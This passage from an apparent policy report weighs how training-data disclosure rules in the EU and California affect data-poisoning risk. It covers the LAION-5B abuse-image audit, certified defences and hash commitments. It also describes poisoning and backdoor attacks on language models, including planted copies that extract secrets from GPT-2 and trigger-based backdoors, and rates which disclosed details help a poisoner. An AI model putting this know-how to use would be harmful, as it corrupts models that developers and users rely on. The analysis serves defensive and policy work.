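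In a test on 250 CIFAR-10 pictures, adding eight copies of each target to the training set raised the share of training pictures that the attacker correctly identified from 7% to 59%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. Eight copies made up about 0.03% of each model's 25,000 training pictures. The attacker needed the target picture but not the rest of the data, and could also use a similar-looking picture instead, which lowered the share by a factor of less than 1.6.

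Tramèr and colleagues also used poison to extract secrets from small versions of GPT-2. They hid random six-digit numbers in about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, each after a 125-token passage. The attacker planted the passage 64 times with zeros in place of the number, so that the model learned to predict zeros and the real number stood out more. The attacker also chose an unusual passage to precede the secret, such as computer code. Together, these changes reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret from 9,018 to 230. The planted copies made up 0.3% of the training data, a larger share than in the test on pictures.

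An attacker who can't choose the text before a secret has to know some of it. Poisoning helped only when the attacker knew more than about eight tokens, or six English words, immediately before the secret. For a medical form or a bank letter, the printed wording might be enough, and the attacker could get it from documentation that describes the form or from a dataset released with only the private numbers blacked out. If a developer released the complete records, the attacker could read the secrets without poisoning anything.

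The later attack on language models in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* similarly requires the attacker to know the format of the private records. For both attacks, a description of the records could therefore help more than a large sample of unrelated training text. The attacker also has to get the poison into the corpus, which a source list might make easier.

### Test questions in the training data

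Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, and people copy the questions into code repositories, forum posts and articles. A crawler may then collect these copies for training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates the scores of models that memorise the answers.

Suppose a share $c$ of the questions leaked into training. If the model answers a share $q$ of the leaked questions correctly and a share $p$ of the others, and the two groups are equally difficult, its score is

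$$(1-c)\,p + c\,q.$$

With $c = 20\%$, $p = 60\%$ and $q = 95\%$, the model scores 67% instead of 60%, which could put it ahead of a better model.

Contamination is usually an accident. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it tried to remove benchmark questions from the data, but a bug in its filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. A developer could also add the questions on purpose, but it would need the benchmark, not another company's training data. In either case, the score misleads the customers, researchers and regulators who rely on it.

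This makes contamination mainly a reliability problem. Outsiders can't raise a model's score by reading its training data, but they can search a released corpus for test questions. Even disclosing only the cut-off date helps, because it shows which benchmarks appeared too late to be in the data. Releasing a contaminated dataset does carry a risk, because other developers may train on it and inflate their own scores.

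### Where disclosure adds most

Full release of private records would help an attacker most, because it removes the need for an attack. Adversarial examples come next. Access to the victim's training data can substantially improve them, but the gain depends on the method, and an attacker may need only the name of a public dataset. Poisoning a model to expose records ranks third. The attacker mainly needs to know the target or the words around it, so a description of the training data helps only if it includes those.

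Disclosing training data does little to help an attacker find credentials that are already on the public web, and almost nothing to help one exploit a contaminated benchmark. A developer can therefore avoid the largest of these risks by describing private data without releasing it, as long as the description doesn't quote the records.

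## What do defenders gain from disclosure?

Disclosure helps people find and fix problems in training data, and this benefit has to be weighed against any help it gives attackers. In the best-documented case, auditors of LAION-5B, the public list of image addresses, found links to images of child sexual abuse. There is no sign that anyone planted them to corrupt a model, but the task resembled a search for poison because the auditors had to find a few thousand bad items among billions.

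### The audit of LAION-5B

Thiel (2023) reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. David Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harm from online technology. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his methods.

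Researchers cannot legally search for such images, so the team had to avoid downloading or looking at any. LAION had published an automatic score for how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit. The team picked out entries with high scores or suspicious captions and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays much the same when someone resizes a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity with permission to view the material, then checked the matches.

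The team used the confirmed matches to find more. LAION-5B came with a numerical representation of each picture's content, so they could search for the pictures with representations closest to that of a confirmed match. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. To find images that no organisation had catalogued, they used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety charity, and sent the most suspicious addresses to the Canadian centre. They also compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with those of known abuse images on a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

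404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected abuse images in the dataset, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, so models trained earlier had probably learned from more such images.

Every step relied on addresses, scores, numerical representations or hashes that LAION had published. Nobody could have done this audit from a summary of the data by category. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but that he could examine this one only because its makers had been open about the data.

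LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset on 19 December, a day before the report came out. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It didn't have to open any of the pictures, because it had computed hashes for the whole dataset in 2023 as a precaution against poisoning, after a warning from Carlini and colleagues.

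LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. But the original list could have led to more abuse images than that, because LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies, and no hash list includes images that child protection organisations have never seen. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he found.

The audit had less effect on models already trained on the list. Thiel said most of the harm came from those models, and that probably thousands were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. An older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out remained easy to get until the week the cleaned list was released, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

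### What the open list exposed

The same openness gave everyone else the web addresses of illegal images, along with scores that made explicit pictures easy to find. Anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures had very likely stored some illegal ones unknowingly.

Even correcting the list was risky. Thiel explained to Hendrix that public repositories keep a record of every change, so deleting only a few thousand addresses would have shown people exactly where to find the abuse images. LAION instead removed about 65 million entries at once, so that only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links led to a suspected abuse image. LAION describes the other links as neutral, although it chose them for their high scores and suspicious wording. People who want the new version must give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

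LAION also cannot control copies of the old list. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop people from passing it on when no central authority hosts the data. LAION could only urge users to delete or clean their copies.

Some of the harm came from how people handled the findings. LAION complains that it first heard of the audit from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure would have given LAION time to act before publication.

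### What a company can do with private data

A developer can scan its own data without publishing any of it. According to Bloomberg's report *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (The Star, 2026), Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in its training data during 2025 and removed them before training. That is far more than Thiel found, but Amazon says it set its scanner to flag doubtful cases and got many false alarms. Google and OpenAI also scan their data and have reported suspected material to NCMEC.

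NCMEC could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they contained almost no information about where the images had come from. Investigators couldn't trace the people who had shared the images or get them taken down. Amazon replied that it didn't have those details because of how it obtained the data. Other companies sent far fewer reports but included enough detail for the police to act on. LAION-5B didn't have this problem because every entry included the image's web address.

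Outside investigators in this case needed a record of where each image came from, which Amazon could have given to NCMEC in confidence. A rule requiring publication couldn't have recovered details that Amazon never kept, but a company that expects to publish its sources has more reason to record them. Secrecy also leaves the public relying on Amazon's word that it removed everything it found.

### Searching a corpus and tracing an answer

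Text corpora need other tools. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that counts and searches. It counts things, such as how many pages each website supplies, by splitting the corpus among many processors and adding up their results. It searches using an index that lists which documents contain each word. Elazar and colleagues examined ten collections and found that about half of the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. They also found personal details and benchmark questions.

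OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, works backwards from a model's answer. Its index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with 4.6 trillion positions, it needs only about 42 steps, because

$$\log_2(4.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42.$$

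OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those least likely to match by chance and shows the user documents that contain them, all within a few seconds.

A match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of others. The tool also misses documents that make the same point in different words. It probably wouldn't help much against the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, because the model produces new nonsense each time. It is better suited to the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' study of agents. If someone caught an agent running that command, they could search the corpus for the attacker's web address and probably find many of the poisoned documents.

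Neither tool appears to have found deliberate poison in any published case. The examples in the OLMoTrace paper involve checking facts and tracing creative phrases and mathematical answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues came closest to a successful search when they found one tarpit page in FineWeb, but they already knew which web addresses to look for. These tools are useful mainly once a defender has some idea what to look for, and they require access to the full corpus.

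### Buyers and downstream developers

Many companies build products on models that someone else trained, and they inherit any poison in the original data. In their 2025 data security guidance, CISA, the NSA and their partners said the original developer should be able to give assurances about its data and sources, and certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. They advised companies using these models to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate first. They also said developers should, where possible, describe their filtering methods and provide test results.

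CISA recommends tracking data provenance in a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. If poisoned data turns up later, the database's owner can work out which source supplied it and which models were trained on it. The certificate is a weaker protection, because a developer could honestly sign it while its data contained a backdoor that nobody had discovered.

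None of this requires publication, since the assurances go to customers. The Business Software Alliance proposed something similar when it said regulators and business customers should see more than the public. This arrangement works for a bank that can require the assurances in a contract, but a hospital researcher who downloads a free model has no contract and depends on what the developer has made public.

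Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, tried to trace such dependencies by hand. They started with PLIP, a medical-imaging model whose makers had used 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B, and found four other published healthcare models built with it. Each model took at least two hours to check, and the search took more than 60 hours in total, because the information was scattered across papers and documents in different formats.

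The danger they traced was probably small. If PLIP's pictures had been a random sample of LAION-5B, the expected number of suspected abuse images among them would be

$$32{,}000 \times \frac{2{,}236}{5.85 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.012,$$

or about a 1% chance of even one. A selection of medical pictures was probably less likely than that to include any. But the search would take just as long if the upstream model contained a dangerous backdoor.

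Wang and colleagues propose machine-readable records that list each model's ingredients, so that a program can warn everyone downstream when an ingredient turns out to be bad. They had published more than 50 of these records by the time of their paper. Their system also lets companies keep some records private and combine them with the public ones.

Software companies already use a similar list, called a software bill of materials, to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their products. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets, but in 2026 the leading AI developers don't appear to publish complete lists of this kind for their training data. The formats also don't specify who should see a list. A 2021 US executive order on government software allowed suppliers to give the list directly to the buyer or put it on a public website.

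An ingredient list is documentation, so it can name a dataset and give its hash without releasing the contents. That would be enough to warn a hospital that its model was trained on a compromised dataset, but it wouldn't help anyone discover the compromise.

### A defence that doesn't need secrecy

Some defences work even if the attacker knows the entire corpus. A simple one, which CISA recommends for web data, is to trust a picture's caption only if it appears with that picture on many different websites. An attacker who knows the rule still has to poison all those sites.

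*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a way to prove how much poisoned data a classifier can tolerate. The developer splits the training data into $k$ groups and trains a separate model on each. All $k$ models then classify each new picture, and the most common answer is used.

The group each example goes into has to depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values in each picture and use the total to choose its group. If they had assigned pictures to groups in turn, an attacker could have added one at the front and shifted all the others into different groups. With their rule, an added picture enters one group and changes at most one vote.

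Suppose nine models look at a road sign, and seven vote "stop" while two vote "speed limit". One poisoned example can at worst turn one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, making it six to three. A second makes it five to four, and "stop" still wins. A third could reverse the result, so this prediction tolerates two poisoned examples. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number it tolerates is

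$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the attacker effectively removes it from one group and adds a new version to another.

The proof holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Someone who knows the whole dataset and the splitting rule can choose which model to corrupt, but each added example can still change only one model's vote. This is the sort of protection Kerckhoffs wanted. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

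This lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column below shows how many pictures could be added or removed with the system still provably correct on half of the test pictures.

| Dataset | Models voting | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
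| German road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

A single ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 usually classifies more than 90% of images correctly. A developer would therefore give up about 20 percentage points of accuracy for protection against nine added pictures, fewer than the 25 used in the Narcissus attack. The trade-off is much better on easy tasks like reading digits, where a model can learn from a few dozen examples.

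Later methods have improved the guarantee without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each example in the training sets of several models, following a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if a model needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, whatever the defence. If the conjecture is true, voting schemes come within a constant factor of the best possible result, as long as the developer uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples.

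These schemes are poorly suited to large language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agree on it. Splitting the 6 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 among 500 models would leave 12 billion each, the amount Souly and colleagues used to train a model with 600 million parameters. The developer would have hundreds of small, weak models instead of one with 32 billion parameters, and would have to run all of them for every request. Voting also works poorly on free text, because two models can give equally good answers in different words.

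A smaller ensemble might still help, though it wouldn't guarantee protection. If a developer split a corpus containing 250 poisoned documents among five models, each would get about 50, and in the tests by Souly and colleagues, 100 weren't enough to poison a model. An attacker who knew the splitting rule could direct all 250 documents to one model, but the other four would outvote it. The attacker would need about 750 to control three of the five. Each model would learn from only a fifth of the text, however. Nobody seems to have tested this approach in pretraining language models.

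### Do many eyes find the problem?

Public datasets give mixed support to an argument often made for openness, that if enough people can look at something, someone will notice its faults. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training programs to detect nudity, was available for download from June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images, about one in a thousand, were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. The centre announced this only in 2025, after more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it.

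Something similar happened with LAION-5B, which had been public for about 21 months when Thiel published his audit. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse images in their datasets as early as 2021. Other people had noticed suspicious entries, but none had measured the problem, partly because the law discouraged them from looking. Thiel began only after someone brought the matter to Stanford, having failed to get anyone else to act. Access to the dataset made the audit possible, but the audit also required legal permission, specialist tools and an organisation willing to spend months on it.

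Finding poison is harder than the child protection groups' task, because they had millions of hashes of known images and nobody has a comparable list of poisoned documents. There is also too much text for people to read. One person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 38,000 years to get through Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens. Random checks are very unlikely to find small amounts of poison. If 250 of 9.7 billion web pages were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain at least one of them about once in 3,900 attempts.

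An automatic detector has to be extraordinarily accurate to do better. Suppose one catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean pages. It would flag

$$9.7 \text{ billion} \times 0.001 = 9.7 \text{ million}$$

clean pages, so only about one flagged page in 39,000 would be poisoned. At a minute each, people would need about 80 working years to review them. A large company could pay for that, but a few volunteers couldn't, and reviewers might not recognise well-written poison when they saw it. A developer could instead discard every flagged page and lose very little data. That would require a detector this good, and the public filters that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested let through most of the ordinary-looking poison. CISA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

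Some kinds of poison are easier to find. A perplexity filter can catch long strings of random characters, and counting repeated phrases can reveal an unusual trigger that an attacker has planted hundreds of times. The developer can use both methods before training, without disclosing the data. Outsiders are most useful when they have a method the developer hasn't tried or are looking for something the developer doesn't want to find.

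Open corpora also help defenders indirectly. Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains and Graf and colleagues' study of poisoned comments both depended on published lists or filters, and companies that keep their own data secret can use the results to improve their defences. In Swire's model, this counts as help to defenders even when nobody finds poison in the dataset itself.

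## What do disclosure laws make public, and can disclosure be made safer?

The people who found abuse images and duplicates in public datasets worked from lists of web addresses, hashes or the data itself. The two main laws on training data disclosure, the EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), mostly require descriptions of the data instead. Neither requires a developer to publish the web addresses it used or its quality-filter settings, which are among the details a poisoner would most want.

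### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Open-source developers must do this too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not the web pages a finished model looks up while answering.

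The provider must name and link to each large public dataset it used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, that the provider used. Smaller datasets need only a general description. Wikipedia made up about 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, so a provider with a similar mix could avoid naming Wikipedia, the best-known target for frontrunning.

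If the provider crawled the web itself, it must name its crawlers, describe how they behave (at paywalls, for example), and state the months in which it collected the data. It must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

These lists could be very long. LAION-400M draws on about 5.6 million domains, and a large company that had crawled that many would have to name 560,000. Its list would extend far beyond famous websites and probably include some domains that will lapse. A small firm would have to name only 1,000. But a provider that gets its web pages from Common Crawl doesn't have to list any domains for them, because the template treats Common Crawl's archives as public datasets.

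Providers can withhold a good deal:

- They don't have to identify individual works or web addresses.
- For data licensed from rights holders, they disclose only that they have such licences and whether the data is text, images or something else.
- They name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.
- They can keep the exact mix secret and give the total size in one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it includes both the smallest corpus that Souly and colleagues poisoned and the one used for Olmo 3.
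- They describe in general terms how they remove illegal content and respect copyright opt-outs, but not how they select data to make the model more capable.

The European Commission explains these limits by the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It doesn't cite any risk of poisoning.

The ratings below are the author's own assessment of how much each item would help someone poison the provider's next model. They are based on the experiments with source lists, filters and surrogate data, but nobody has tested them directly.

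| Item in the EU summary | Value to a poisoner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Medium | Anyone can search these datasets for weak points, but attackers would guess the famous ones |
| Top crawled domains | Medium to high | The list shows which forums and other open sites the provider used and may use again |
| Crawler names and behaviour | Low | Website owners already see most crawlers in their logs |
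| Months of collection | Low | The period is over, though a regular pattern could help predict the next crawl |
| Size, in broad ranges | Almost none | The number of documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly depends on corpus size |
| Types of content and languages | Low | This helps an attacker choose a surrogate dataset, but is easy to guess |
| Whether the provider has licensed data | Almost none | The provider doesn't name its suppliers |
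| Other private datasets | Low | The provider names only those already known |
| Products that supply user data | Medium | Anyone with an account could submit poisoned material |
| Models used to generate data | Low | An attacker would first have to corrupt the other model |
| Removal of illegal content | Low | The description is general, and most poison isn't illegal |

### California's twelve items

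AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics. Systems used only for security are exempt.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill became weaker. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. Opponents said the terms were vague, the demands were technically difficult and trade secrets were poorly protected. Legislators settled for a high-level summary and let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. The law doesn't set a standard format, so a developer can cover a topic in one sentence. The ratings in this table are again the author's own assessment, and they assume a somewhat fuller answer.

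| Item in AB 2013 | Value to a poisoner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Low to medium | A named public dataset helps, but "publicly available data" doesn't |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Almost none | This doesn't show where to plant anything |
| 3. Number of data points | Almost none | As with the EU's size ranges, an attacker can do without it |
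| 4. Types of data points or labels | Low | This could improve a surrogate dataset for a specialised model |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Almost none | Legal status doesn't affect whether outsiders can edit the data |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Almost none | The answer needn't name the seller |
| 7. Personal information | Low | This could identify a model worth poisoning to expose records |
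| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Almost none | Statistics about groups give an attacker little to target |
| 9. Cleaning and processing | Low to medium | An attacker would gain from learning that the developer rewrites web pages, for example |
| 10. Period of collection | Low to medium | A notice that collection is continuing shows that it isn't too late |
| 11. Dates of first use | Low | These dates have passed, though they may hint at a schedule |
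| 12. Use of synthetic data | Low | An attacker would still need a way to influence that data |

### What developers have published

Smaller developers were the first to publish EU summaries of training content. In a peer-reviewed study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss National AI Initiative, the open project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also included a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that had a similar layout but wasn't labelled as an official summary. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

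They assessed the documents on up to 242 criteria, such as whether a field was complete and easy to understand, and combined the results into scores for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, the Swiss model family, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft's only reply to a question about public data was that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

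A good score means that a developer filled in the template properly, but a properly completed template can still reveal little. Bria, for example, scored 87% and 95%, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost no information. One person scored each document and a second checked the scores, so other assessors might have scored the documents differently.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published summaries of their training data by March 2026. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026, and the researchers suspected that companies were taking advantage of the delay. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were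 on the EU market before August 2025.

The Commission can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries or joined informal compliance talks. A leading developer that joined the talks could therefore have received no request even if it hadn't published a summary. No later survey appears to have checked which leading developers have published a summary since March.

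In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets the requests as the end of a cooperative grace period. No fine for a missing summary appears to have followed by early December 2026. The public also has no simple way to report a missing summary, because the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on someone else's model have a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously.

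OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have posted statements under California's AB 2013. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as short and general. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube, but acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some about how it acquires and processes data.

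It is too early to see the effect of either law in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2025 edition, in which the average score fell to 40 out of 100, came out in December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could enforce its rule. There seems to be no newer edition, since *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still cited that one at the end of October 2026.

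### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop AB 2013. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown its own datasets or methods were unusually sensitive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

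The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but to get an injunction the company had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief in May. In July, California replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers don't have to hand over their datasets. The appeal was still pending when Orr wrote in late October. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill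 all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company could undermine other transparency laws as well.

Security seems to have played little or no part in the case. Accounts of the complaint, the motion and the ruling describe disputes over trade secrets, speech and vagueness, and none mentions poisoning. In the complaint, xAI warned that the law gives "competitors a roadmap". The Business Software Alliance also used the word "roadmap" when it warned NIST about adversaries. xAI had good reason to present any evidence it had that a summary would help attackers, although its constitutional claims didn't depend on such evidence.

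### The criticism that summaries reveal too little

Supporters of transparency have the opposite complaint. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what disclosure laws promise and what they achieve.

One gap is between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. Neither law entitles a photographer to find out whether a model learned from her pictures. Someone checking whether the data represents the whole population needs a large random sample or the full dataset. Finding poison would also usually require access to the data, though it isn't among the purposes that Shen and colleagues analyse.

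Enforcement is another gap. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, so the likely route is California's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law could be cheaper. Checking a summary is also hard without the data behind it. Shen and colleagues point out that food labels are much easier to verify, yet when US regulators tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content.

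Finally, disclosure may not change behaviour. Readers may not understand a summary, or may have no better model to switch to if every developer trains on much the same web data. Companies can also comply unhelpfully, for example by listing thousands of sources without showing which matter. Shen and colleagues therefore want laws to serve journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret the information for others.

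Orr doubts finer detail would be enough. A list of sources shows what a developer used but not why, and he thinks people need the reasons to challenge a choice. He wants to know, for example, how crawlers find new pages and what determines which ones they collect first.

Publishing a crawler's exact rules could help an attacker more than naming a famous dataset would. Someone who knew that a crawler favours pages with many incoming links could create links to a poisoned page. But a developer could explain why it left out a language or favoured news sites without publishing them.

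### More detail for fewer people

The EU already requires providers to disclose more to some audiences than to others. The public gets the summary, but providers must also give certain documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on their models (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Giving the detailed version to customers rather than the public still lets buyers check where data came from and learn whether they depend on a compromised dataset. It also hinders attackers who would use those details to buy lapsed domains or write pages that pass a particular filter. But an attacker can become a customer, and any recipient can leak a document. A developer should therefore give customers only information it could accept becoming public, such as dataset names and hashes, and keep future crawl dates private.

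This design hurts independent outsiders most. David Thiel's team were neither customers nor regulators of LAION, and their audit depended on a list that anyone could download.

Giving auditors or regulators access to the data itself would preserve more of the defensive benefit of a full release, because they could run the same searches. They wouldn't need a copy of the corpus, which someone might steal, because the developer could run their searches on its own computers and return only the results. The auditors would need a way to check that the developer had searched everything. Attackers would learn almost nothing, so this would hinder every attack that starts from published details.

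One precedent is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a US court let data owners inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorised use. Regulators are less prepared. The AI Office can demand documents and test models, but the European Commission says it won't check whether a provider used specific works. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few AI experts. A small group of auditors would also try fewer ideas than the public might, and would need freedom to report findings that embarrass the developer.

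### Publishing after training ends

The EU doesn't require providers to publish the summary of their training data until they put the model on the market. By then training is over, so the disclosure comes too late to help anyone poison that model. Outsiders can still audit the data and trace the model's answers to it, but they can't get anything removed before that model learns from it.

The protection for the next model depends on how many sources the developer replaces. In the example of the 20 websites, suppose the developer publishes its 5 sources after training, then keeps 4 of them for its next model and adds one new site. An attacker who posts on one site from the old list has an 80% chance of reaching the new corpus, compared with 25% for a blind guess. If the developer keeps only one of the 5, the chance falls to 20%, which is worse than guessing. Large developers rarely change their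 main sources, so the old list would usually help an attacker.

Publishing later may not protect models that keep learning. When a provider trains a model further on new data, the EU requires it to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Those updates may describe sources the provider is still collecting from. Publishing later also doesn't protect people who rebuild a dataset from its web addresses.

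### Answering questions about one domain

The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular site that isn't on the public list of domains. Shen and colleagues argue that people need such answers about individual documents to enforce their copyright or learn whether a model used their personal information. No law they examined requires providers to give them.

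A developer that answers anyone's questions about any domain reveals about as much as it would by publishing its list. Twenty questions would reveal all the useful sites in the example above, and a program could send millions. The developer could instead answer only people who prove that they control the domain, for instance by placing a code on the site. That would hinder attackers looking for forums to post on, because they don't own them. Beyond what the server's logs already show, a site's owner would learn only whether any of the content survived filtering.

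The buyer of an expired domain would pass that check, so a developer should refuse questions about domains that have changed hands since it collected the data. An attacker could also plant poison on their own site, ask whether it got into the training data, and use the answer to improve the next attempt. If the developer answered only about whole domains, and only after training ended, that feedback would be slower and less precise.

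Someone who asks whether a text was used to train a model can't easily check the answer, which also depends on what counts as use. An inspector who searches the corpus for matching strings of words might miss a paraphrase or a translation. The model's output isn't conclusive either, because a model can reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on any matching string from it, as Liu and colleagues (cited by Shen and colleagues) showed.

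### Proving what a model was trained on

Cryptography could make some of these answers checkable. A developer can hash every document, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash remains. Publishing that hash before training commits the developer to the whole list of documents, because changing any document would change the final hash.

To prove later that a document was on the list, the developer reveals one neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the result. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web pages, the number of levels is

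$$\lceil \log_2(9.7 \times 10^9) \rceil = 34,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes about one kilobyte. If the developer also sorts the list by hash, it can prove that a document is absent by showing the two entries between which it would have to be.

An attacker can't learn from the published hash which sites to target. If someone later discovers a poisoned document, the developer can still prove whether that exact document was in the corpus, which is one of the benefits of disclosure. The hash also makes it harder for anyone, such as an employee or the new owner of a lapsed domain, to swap files between the commitment and the training run. It doesn't help anyone notice poison already in the corpus when the developer committed to it.

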